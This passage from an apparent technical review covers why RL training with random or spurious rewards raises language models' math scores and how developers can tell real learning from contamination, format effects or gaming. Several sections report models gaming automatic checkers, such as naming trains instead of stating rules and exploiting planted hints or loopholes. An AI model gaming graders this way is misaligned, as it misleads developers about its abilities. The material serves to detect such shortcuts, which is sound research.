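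Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that training with random rewards can considerably raise or lower a model's reasoning scores, both with GRPO and with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO builds on. A single control run with random rewards may therefore mislead, so developers should repeat it with several seeds and for as many steps as the real run.

A model that doesn't improve when trained with random rewards may still improve with other rewards that don't require correct answers. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the random reward was the only one without a clear benefit, and rewarding wrong answers still helped. Adding format-only and wrong-answer rewards to the controls would detect gains that come from finishing an answer or reaching a plausible one.

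For long answers, a developer can shuffle the references so that the reward compares each rollout with another question's reference. In a medical dataset, this reward still favours clinical vocabulary, a typical length and a standard layout, but it no longer favours the right diagnosis. If training with shuffled references produces most of the gain that correct references produce, the policy has mainly learned what medical answers look like.

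## Explanations of why random rewards can raise scores

Training with coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, even though a coin flip contains no information about which answers are correct. This is especially puzzling because GRPO's updates should cancel out on average when rewards are random.

### Why the updates should cancel

The advantages within a group always add up to zero, and a coin flip treats every rollout alike, so each rollout's expected advantage is zero. GRPO multiplies the advantage by the direction that would make the rollout $y_i$ to question x more likely. The coin flip doesn't depend on the rollout, so the average of this product equals the product of the averages:

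$$\mathbb{E}[A_i]=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x)\big]=0$$

The plain policy gradient is therefore zero on average, whatever the odds of the coin.

Individual updates still change the model. If the coin happens to reward only the one correct rollout out of four, the update is the same as with a perfect checker, though the next group may undo it. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, calculate how much such updates vary and point out that they can shift a model's average behaviour even though their mean is zero. For example, a model that scores 2.5% can lose at most 2.5 points but gain up to 97.5, so large random changes can raise its average score much more than they can lower it.

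Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4%, high enough for its score to fall substantially, so its gain needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues investigated whether clipping, which the calculation above leaves out, could explain the gain.

### The clipping account

GRPO can make several updates from one batch of rollouts. For each token, it tracks the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the rollout:

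$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

With the usual limit of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once ρ exceeds 1.2 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if its advantage is negative. This keeps one batch from changing the model too much.

Suppose the coin gives a token an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal odds. The average push on its probability then depends on how far the token has already moved:

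| Ratio ρ | Push after +1 | Push after −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Between the clipping limits, the pushes on a token's probability cancel on average. Outside them, the average push is back towards the old probability. A token with an old probability of 0.02 can cross both limits, which are 0.016 and 0.024. A token with an old probability of 0.85 cannot cross its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore never stops this token from rising, but still pushes it back up on average if it falls below 0.68. The same asymmetry applies to every token with an old probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

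As a result, training with random rewards reinforces whatever the model already tends to write. If that tendency is useful, as writing Python was for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, strengthening it raises the score. Shao and colleagues use this to explain both why scores rise and why the effect differs between model families, which have different tendencies.

### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the gains, they should disappear without it. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards, several times each with and without clipping. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also tightened the clipping limit to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% whatever the limit.

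Mao and colleagues note that the appendix of *Spurious Rewards* also reports occasional high-scoring runs without clipping. In one of their own experiments, on the open model OLMo-2, no token crossed a clipping limit, yet five of the 30 random-reward runs gained more than ten points, and one rose from 16.0% to 85.5%. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a large gain, although it might make gains more consistent.

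Chen and colleagues also put a bound on the size of the effect. In their runs, the share of tokens that crossed a limit averaged about 0.1% and never exceeded 0.2%. From this they calculate that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

The bound is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares the typical sizes of the unclipped part and the correction but ignores their directions. The unclipped part is large but mostly cancels across groups, while a small correction that always pointed the same way would accumulate. Over n groups, the sum of a cancelling term grows roughly with √n and the sum of a constant term grows with n, so a correction 17 times smaller could match the unclipped part's total after about 17², or 289, groups. The original experiment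 had 19,200. Real corrections won't all point the same way, so this is the most favourable case for the clipping account, but the bound doesn't rule it out.

### What clipping does to entropy

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping mainly lowers entropy, the variety in the policy's output. In their runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

They also derive the effect of random rewards alone. For a policy with only two options, a small unclipped update lowers entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability below 0.824. Above that, it raises entropy on average, so an already concentrated policy tends to spread out. They estimate the equivalent condition for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions and find that it predicts rising entropy for 358 of them, which fits the unclipped runs.

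Lower entropy helps if the policy's most likely answer is correct. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. If it learns to always give the more likely answer, its accuracy rises to 100%. With the percentages reversed, the same change would lower its accuracy from 40% to zero.

Chen and colleagues found no fixed link between entropy and accuracy in their experiments. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems with clipping, entropy fell but the score fluctuated without meaningful improvement. Without clipping, some runs improved while entropy rose.

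### Whether stronger models gain more

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already answer most of their training questions correctly. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, gained about as much on MATH-500 as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the model's gradients exploded and the score dropped sharply. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, improved on the AIME problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains on MATH-500.

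Their explanation compares random rewards with a perfect checker. In a group of 16 rollouts of which n are correct, a perfect checker gives the correct ones a combined reward of n(1 − n/16) above the group's average. Coin flips give them zero on average, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{n\,(16-n)}{16}$$

The loss is 4 when half the rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues also prove that, when most rollouts are correct, less of the loss comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones.

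This helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise. On average, random rewards remove the entire signal in every group, and a strong model loses little only because it would have learned little from a perfect checker. The formula also gives 1.75 when just two rollouts are correct, so by this measure a very weak model loses no more than a very strong one.

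The evidence that the gains don't depend on familiar questions is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems whose listed sources differ from those in Qwen2.5-Math's documentation. But they measured the main gains on MATH-500, which the models may have seen. They also describe the Llama model's base and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, but write elsewhere that nobody has reported contamination in Llama.

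### Where the set-ups differ

According to Chen and colleagues, the original experiment's prompt left out the usual Qwen instruction to put the final answer in a box, while theirs included it. Without that instruction, a model can raise its score just by learning the format. Chen and colleagues say they matched all the other settings, but they list a batch size of 128, while the original used 64 questions per step.

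Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards could also lower scores, but they changed more of the setup. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, trained on different questions and used one fifth of the learning rate. Disagreements between these studies are therefore weak evidence against any one explanation.

### Random rewards at different stages of a model's development

Mao and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied how much the model had already learned. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies that its developers saved throughout training and published. The developers first trained the model on 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text (pre-training), then on up to 50 billion tokens of selected material that included school arithmetic (mid-training).

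The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. They trained each checkpoint for 500 steps, with one question and four rollouts per step, using either correct-answer or coin-flip rewards. The gains below are averages over four runs with correct-answer rewards and eight with coin-flip rewards. The figures in the last row come from the individual runs.

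| Checkpoint | Score before | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pre-training | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 |

They call the first three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic, meaning self-taught. The autodidactic stage is much less stable than its name suggests. The average gain from random rewards exceeded ten points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints and was negative at four. At the checkpoint where the average gain was 26.8 points, four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, while two others ended at 5% or less.

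Other models and tasks partly followed the same order. OLMo-3-7B gained from random rewards only late in mid-training, and SmolLM2-1.7B did not gain from them at any of the four checkpoints tested. In a simple lookup task about invented people and cities, correct rewards already worked well at a stage when they barely helped with arithmetic.

### Training on random tokens

Mao and colleagues then trained the last mid-training checkpoint on altered questions. In one version, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer. In another, the whole prompt was random tokens. The rewards were coin flips, and the test always used real arithmetic problems. Before this training, the checkpoint scored 20.5%.

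| Training input | Runs | Best score | Average score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Questions with shuffled words | 16 | 55.5% | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Exam questions from other subjects | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the maths instruction | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
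| Random tokens alone | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

In the most striking result, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% with no readable questions or meaningful rewards, but this was the best of 32 runs, and the average fell by 3 points. Gains could also disappear, as in one run on the exam questions that reached 86.0% at step 300 and ended at 22.5%.

The instruction clearly made large score changes more common. Of the 32 runs on random tokens with the instruction, 16 moved by more than ten points in either direction, compared with none without it. The evidence that the instruction made improvement more likely is weaker, because four gains with it and none without it could be chance (p = 0.125). The two versions also differed in vocabulary, because the researchers removed digits and words such as "answer" and "solve" from the prompts without the instruction.

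Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar contrast, with eight runs per version. Qwen's scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction and from 43% to 51% without it. Llama's best run with the instruction reached 64.0%, but its average fell below its starting score. Neither model's contrast remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues interpret these results through what they call reachability, the best expected score that further training can achieve from a given starting point:

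$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\big[S(m_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, m is any training method the researcher allows, B is the training budget and S is the test score after training. The expectation averages over the method's random draws.

The idea is useful because models with equal scores can differ in how much they gain from training. Two pre-training checkpoints each scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55.0%.

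The researchers measure what a model can achieve without being told which answers are right, so they allow only methods that use no information about correctness. Random-reward training is one such method, and they prove that replacing the answer checker with any other would not change the training. The average gain from random rewards is therefore a lower bound on the best possible gain from such methods.

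By this definition, the relevant figure for random tokens with the instruction is the average change of −3 points, not the best run's gain of 48, because picking the best run requires the correct answers. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of N runs adds at most log₂N bits of information, or 5 bits for 32 runs. But even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one.

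### The same rollouts for two checkpoints

A model's own rollouts affect its training, so a later checkpoint might gain more just because it writes better answers. To test this, Mao and colleagues saved rollouts from the end of pre-training and from early mid-training, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set. They ran each combination 16 times, without clipping.

| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
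|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

With either set of rollouts, the later checkpoint gained more on average. Rollout quality can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints trained on the same rollouts. The statistical support is modest, since only one of six planned tests remained significant after correction, and that test concerned the size of the changes regardless of direction.

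How the program extracted answers also affected the results. Some checkpoints answered the question and then invented another one, and the program could take its number from the invented part. When the researchers cut off each output before the invented question, the pre-training checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint's barely changed, from 13.5% to 14.5%. After training on random rewards, the pre-training checkpoint's score fell to between 21% and 29%, and the mid-training checkpoint's rose to between 38% and 39%.

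A model that learns to stop, or to present its answer differently, can therefore appear to have learned arithmetic. Scoring can also miss correct arithmetic. In the main experiment, 15 random-reward runs on mid-training checkpoints ended at 50% or more, but 11 of them scored zero when the program required the requested answer format. At least some of the rejected answers were correct. For example, the best run on the exam questions correctly worked out 84 − 24 = 60 but left out the marker.

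### Testing the accounts against each other

Existing habits best explain the differences between model families, because researchers can measure a habit and its usefulness before training. Strengthening the habit of writing Python should help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was usually right when it wrote Python, but not OLMo2-7B-SFT, which was usually wrong when it did. This part of Shao and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on clipping, so the results of runs without clipping don't contradict it. But it doesn't explain what would consistently strengthen habits when the average update is zero.

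Model strength could explain the failure of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but not the OLMo-2 results. Random rewards raised the score of an OLMo-2 checkpoint that started at 13.5% and lowered the score of a later one that started at 20.5%. In the shared-rollout experiment, with the text cut before the next question, the stronger checkpoint got worse and the weaker one improved. That experiment used saved rollouts, so it doesn't directly test Chen and colleagues' theory, which assumes that a model trains on its own rollouts.

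Reachability describes such differences but doesn't explain them, because it is defined as what training can achieve with a given model. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the internal property responsible, and that the mechanism could be as shallow as a more reliable way of choosing words.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) support a rival explanation, that the model memorised test answers from contaminated training data. But memorised answers can't easily explain gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards could produce those gains by strengthening the model's existing habits, because a useful way of working or presenting an answer carries over to questions the model has never seen.

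If clipping explains the gains, they should disappear when clipping has no effect. This is the clearest testable prediction from any of the explanations, and in its strict form it failed. The explanation based on model strength is also testable, since it implies that a model should gain less on harder questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did gain less on the AIME problems.

The three stages of reachability rule out much less, excluding only the case where a model improves with random rewards but not with correct ones. Mao and colleagues say they have proved that correct rewards improve a model at least as much as random ones, but their inequality compares random rewards only with other methods that use no information about correctness. Their more specific claim, that the model's response depends on the prompt containing a recognisable task, is easier to test, and results from three models give it some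 support.

The OLMo-2 runs may not show the same effect as the original result. Each of their updates used four rollouts, whereas Shao and colleagues used 1,024 per step, so much more of the random variation would have cancelled out in the original runs. Large random changes would be expected to produce the OLMo-2 pattern of frequent collapses and a few very high scores, but the original's repeatable rise of about 20 points suggests a more consistent influence.

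A better test would train the same checkpoints with and without clipping, at both batch sizes, and measure average scores on new problems. It would also record how often each model uses a known habit before and after training. The test would need many runs, because four gains in 32 runs, for example, are compatible with a true success rate from 3.5% to 29%.

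## Checking whether a higher score reflects learning

A model's score can rise after training for at least four reasons. The model may have gained a new ability, or it may make better use of one it already had, for example by finishing its solutions more often. It may recall answers from its earlier training data. Or it may have learned to write answers that the grader scores higher even though they are no better. Several of these can contribute to the same gain, but further tests can help separate them.

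| Reason for the higher score | What further tests should show |
|---|---|
| New ability | The model solves new questions that the untrained model failed in many attempts |
| Easier use of an old ability | The untrained model already solves the same questions in some attempts, or with a better prompt |
| Recall of memorised answers | The gain shrinks on questions written after the model's training data |
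| Adaptation to the grader | The gain shrinks when a different grader marks the same answers |

### Completing a question from its first part

A model that has memorised a benchmark should be able to finish its questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* describes a test in which a model receives the first 60% of a problem and has to continue it. The table shows how often three base models wrote the missing 40% word for word.

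| Question set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (older competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Guessing can't explain a rate of 54.6%, especially since the rate falls to zero on the newest questions. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly.

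Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 2.4%, but this comparison is of limited use because that model solved only 1.6% of the complete problems under the same settings. The instruction-tuned Llama, a fairer comparison, solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so a model can sometimes reach the right answer from part of a question without having memorised it.

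A high reconstruction rate is good evidence that a model has seen the questions, but a model with a low rate may still have seen them. The base version of Qwen3-14B reconstructed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while the version with further training reconstructed 7.4%. It is better to run this test on the base version where one is available.

### Arithmetic problems generated after the model

Having seen a question doesn't mean that a model answers it from memory. To find out whether random rewards also help on unfamiliar questions, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. One of the 5-step problems is

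$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365$$

A model would rarely match all the decimals, so an exact-match reward would almost always be zero. The researchers used a graded reward instead. For an answer a and a reference b,

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the problem above, 8586 earns 0.9998, 8587 earns 0.50, and 9000 still earns 0.48.

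Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, with separate runs for 5-step and 10-step problems. With correct rewards, the score rose steadily and passed the untrained model's score from the best of 16 attempts. Rewards set by coin flip or given for a popular wrong answer produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the 10-step problems. Performance collapsed when the correct reward was inverted.

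They conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because of contamination, not mathematical strength. The result shows that the gains don't carry over to every unfamiliar task, but the two tests differ in more than familiarity. Qwen tends to write Python and make up the output, which suits MATH-500 but may be useless for a long calculation with decimals. Mao and colleagues also saw occasional large gains from random rewards on newly generated word problems, although with a different model. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a closer comparison.

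The researchers also used ROUGE-L to measure how much each model's answers overlapped before and after training. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on 5-step arithmetic, and they take this difference as a sign of recall. Correct rewards produced almost the same difference, 0.56 against 0.23, so it may reflect the two kinds of text rather than recall.

### Layers that may be involved in recall

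*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which processes text through 28 layers in sequence. The researchers selected questions that the model got wrong before training on spurious rewards and right afterwards, and treated the correct answers as recalled. They compared these questions with "stable" ones that the model got right both times.

In an intervention called patching, the researchers copied the trained model's internal activity at a single layer into the untrained model and checked how many correct answers returned. Many did when the activity came from layers up to 20, but far fewer did at layer 21. The effect came mainly from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer thought to store facts. Llama did not show this pattern. Based on this and other measurements, the researchers propose that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of an answer and that layers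 21–22 adapt the rest of the model's processing to it.

They then restored the original feed-forward weights in some layers and tested the trained model on the questions they had classed as recalled.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained, with trained weights in layers 18–22 | – | 46% |
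| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Layers 18–20 clearly matter for these answers, but the last two rows weaken the rest of the argument. The untrained model got 78% of the MATH-500 group right, even though the researchers had selected these questions because it failed them. Many of those failures must have been due to chance and would have been reversed on a second attempt. On MinervaMath, the trained weights in layers 18–22 alone produced none of the gain. MinervaMath is also a doubtful example of contamination, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct almost none of its questions.

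In a more selective intervention, the researchers used a detector at layer 19 to identify signs of recall, and halved the activity of 50 neurons whenever it found them. The detector was triggered by 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. This ties 15% of the new correct answers to the proposed mechanism. That figure still needs to be compared with the effect of disturbing 50 unrelated neurons, because the trained model had answered all 128 correctly and could only get worse. Scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench stayed the same, but only because the detector was never triggered, so the neurons were left unchanged.

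The probabilities the models assigned to text are better evidence of recall. As training on wrong answers continued, Qwen assigned higher probability to the true answers to MATH-500 questions but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo assigned lower probability to both.

LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because the model could not reconstruct any of these questions. Random rewards cannot have taught the model the solutions either. The researchers suggest that all three kinds of training improved the format of the answers and drew out abilities the model already had. The same questions may also have improved because those the model already solved in some attempts would be the most likely to change from wrong to right under any training, or by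 chance.

### Renaming the objects in a problem

Newer questions help detect recall, but a policy can exploit a weak grader on new questions too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) detect such exploitation with isomorphic perturbation testing, which changes the names in a problem but keeps its logical structure.

In these tasks, a model receives descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones travel east. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "A train with a red car goes east." The shortcut is to answer "train0 goes east", which states no rule. A checker accepts both answers if it tests only whether they sort the given trains correctly.

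The test renames train0 and train1 as t1 and t2, keeps the colours the same, and checks each original answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer that names train0 fails because no train has that name any more. The researchers don't need a new answer from the model or access to its reasoning or weights.

The table gives results for the hardest 250 tasks. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is roughly what the ordinary checker would have reported.

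| Model | Correct after renaming | Correct only with the original names | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

By the ordinary score, GPT-5 nano would look much better than GPT-5, although it found a valid rule in only 3% of the tasks.

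Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, because models without such training never used them. But two OLMo-3 models with this training didn't use them either, and the training methods of the OpenAI models are presumed. Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker as the reward and the other with the renaming test. In the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the scores on the two tests diverged around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The scores did not diverge in the copy trained with the renaming test.

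The method requires some part of the problem, such as the names of trains or the labels of multiple-choice options, that can change without affecting what counts as a good answer. Treatment plans and essays have fewer such parts. For example, replacing one drug name with another would change the treatment itself.

### Removing a hint or a loophole

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it more directly by removing it. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in mathematics training to create known examples. In one version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt as the question's index number. In another, the checker accepted any answer that was correct or divisible by 5.

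Hints and loopholes need different tests because a hint is part of the input and a loophole is part of the checker. For hints, the researchers removed the hint and had the model answer again. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the original success as a shortcut. For loopholes, they kept the answer and rescored it with the loophole closed. For example, if the reference is 12, an answer of 15 passes the flawed checker but fails the repaired one. Models that had learned to use the index number scored well with it but failed when it was missing or misleading.

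The hint test can mislead if the model answers only once in each condition. A model that solves a question half the time has a 25% chance of being right with the hint and wrong without it, even if it ignores the hint. Sampling several answers in each condition would fix this. Rescoring has a different limitation. A policy that always answers with a multiple of 5 will sometimes be right by luck, and those answers pass both checkers.

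Both tests require the developer to know what to remove. To detect unknown shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning and measured how strongly it already favoured one answer. The model tended to be confident early when it used a shortcut. In mathematics, this measure separated shortcuts from ordinary reasoning with an AUC between 0.78 and 0.93 for a 3-billion-parameter model, but in code the range was only 0.64 to 0.77. Early confidence can also mean that a question is easy, so it justifies inspecting an answer but doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

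### Why 7.7 points is not the amount learned

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, scores rose 29.1 points with rewards based on correct answers and 21.4 points with random rewards. The 7.7-point difference could be far from the amount of mathematics learned from the correct answers, as a question-by-question count shows.

The untrained model failed 253 of the 500 questions. For simplicity, we assume that neither run lost any question the model could already answer. The run trained with correct answers then gained about 146 of the failed questions, and the run trained with random rewards gained 107. We can't tell from the scores how many of these were the same questions, so all three columns below are consistent with the scores.

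| Questions the untrained model failed | Complete overlap | Partial overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained in both runs | 107 | 53 | 0 |
| Gained only with correct answers | 39 | 93 | 146 |
| Gained only with random rewards | 0 | 54 | 107 |
| Gained in neither run | 107 | 53 | 0 |

The difference is always 39 questions, or about 7.7 points, but the number of questions gained only by training with correct answers ranges from 39 to 146, depending on how much the two models' gains overlap. Even complete overlap wouldn't show whether the higher scores reflect learning, because the two models may solve the same question in different ways. For example, one may have learned the algebra, while the other writes a Python program and guesses its output.

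Effects also need not add up. Suppose that training with correct answers has two independent effects: it improves the model's use of old habits as much as random rewards do, and it teaches new mathematics. Some questions would benefit from both effects but can count only once. Let h be the share of failed questions that better habits fix and m the share that new mathematics would fix by itself. The share fixed by at least one of them is

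$$1-(1-h)(1-m)$$

The random run gives h = 21.4/50.6 ≈ 0.423, and the correct-answer run gives a combined share of 29.1/50.6 ≈ 0.575. Solving for m gives about 0.264, so the new mathematics alone would have raised the score by 0.264 × 50.6, or about 13 points. This estimate depends on assuming independence, just as 7.7 depends on assuming that the effects add.

Finally, repeating the two runs with new random seeds would give a different result. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. A 7.7-point difference is then less than two standard deviations from zero.

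### Comparing the runs question by question

The developer can fill in the table above by testing the untrained model and both trained models on the same questions. The results also show how precise the 7.7-point figure is for these particular runs. With complete overlap, the 95% margin of error from using only 500 questions is about 2.4 points. With no overlap, it is 6.2 points, because one run scores higher than the other on many more questions.

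Each model should answer every question several times, because a model may fail on one attempt at a question it can often solve. Many of the questions classed as failures in the 78% score above were of this kind. The developer can then read both models' answers to a sample of the questions gained in both runs and record whether the models used the same method.

A breakdown by question can also show losses that don't appear in the average. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained on their own majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Yet the average score stayed flat or rose, presumably because the models became more reliable on problems they could already solve.

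### Checks for a project without an automatic checker

Suppose a team has trained a model on medical questions with a reward that compares each rollout with an expert-written reference answer, and has no program that can decide whether a new answer is correct. The middle four checks below are part of a reporting protocol that Gupta and Joshi recommend. The first, the starting score, and the last, expert grading, come from other work. The check that takes the least work comes first, and expert grading comes after the other checks have tested other explanations for the higher score.

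| Check | What it rules out if the gain survives |
|---|---|
| 1. A properly measured starting score | The training only made up for a poor prompt or unsuitable settings |
| 2. A run with random rewards | The same gain appears without any information from the references |
| 3. A second model family | The gain depends on the habits or earlier data of one family |
| 4. Questions newer than the model | The model recalls answers it had already seen |
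| 5. Several answers per question | The result is a lucky sample, or the model merely gives more often an answer it could already find |
| 6. Blind expert grading of a subset | The model has adapted to the grader |

The first five checks require an LLM judge that sees the reference and was not used in the reward. The same judge should score all the models.

To measure the starting score, the team should try several prompts on a separate set of questions and use the one with which the untrained model scores highest. One prompt should omit the official chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it.

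Apart from the reward, the random-reward run should match the real run in everything, including the choice of checkpoint. The protocol also recommends a format-only run. For long medical answers, the team should add a run with shuffled references.

Testing a second model family matters because 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Another size of Qwen wouldn't count, since it may share the same training data. If the second model doesn't improve, the original gain may still be real, because the second model may lack the knowledge needed to benefit from the references.

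New questions should match the old ones in subject and difficulty, or a smaller gain may only mean the new set is harder. The team could ask its experts to write cases after the model's release and keep the cases and reference answers offline. It can also run the reconstruction test on its older questions.

Sampling several answers to each question from the untrained model shows how often it already succeeds. If it solved a question in 3 of 16 attempts and the trained model solves it in 14, training has made an existing ability more reliable. If it never succeeded in 16 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. With 64 failures, that limit falls to about 5%. On multiple-choice questions, an occasional success over many attempts may be a guess, so the team should read some of the successful answers before crediting the untrained model with the ability.

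### Grading answers without knowing their source

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to run the expert check. The researchers mixed 300 solutions that three AI models had written for difficult science problems and hid which model wrote each one. Then 21 experts with doctorates in mathematics, physics or chemistry judged whether each solution derived its answer or reached it by a shortcut such as guessing. The researchers checked separately whether the final answers were correct.

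The experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an automatic judge had flagged, so this figure doesn't estimate how common shortcuts are in AI answers generally. They also tested an improved automatic judge against the experts' labels. It found only 61% of the shortcuts that the experts had identified, so an LLM judge can't simply replace the experts here.

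Excluding correct answers that relied on shortcuts can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 had more correct answers than Kimi-K3, 48.1% against 46.9%. According to the automatic judge, however, 21% of GPT-5.5's correct answers relied on shortcuts, compared with 11% of Kimi-K3's. With those answers excluded, Kimi-K3 was ahead, 41.7% against 38.0%.

Experts need to agree beforehand on which methods count as valid. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It searched near the sixth root of the product and multiplied the candidates until one set matched. The researchers call this a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right. A team that cares about correct answers should accept this solution, but one that wants to test number theory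 might not.

For the medical project, experts could grade answers from three models to 100 new questions. The models would be the untrained model with its best prompt, the model trained on random rewards and the model trained on the references. The experts should see the 300 answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one, and score correctness and reasoning separately. Two experts should grade some of the same answers to measure how much their standards differ. Ren and colleagues couldn't measure this because only one expert labelled each solution.

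One hundred questions are enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. If the model trained on references does better than the random-reward model on 25 questions and worse on 10, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.017). If it does better on 18 and worse on 10, an advantage of 8 points, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The team would then need more questions before it could claim that the references taught the model anything.
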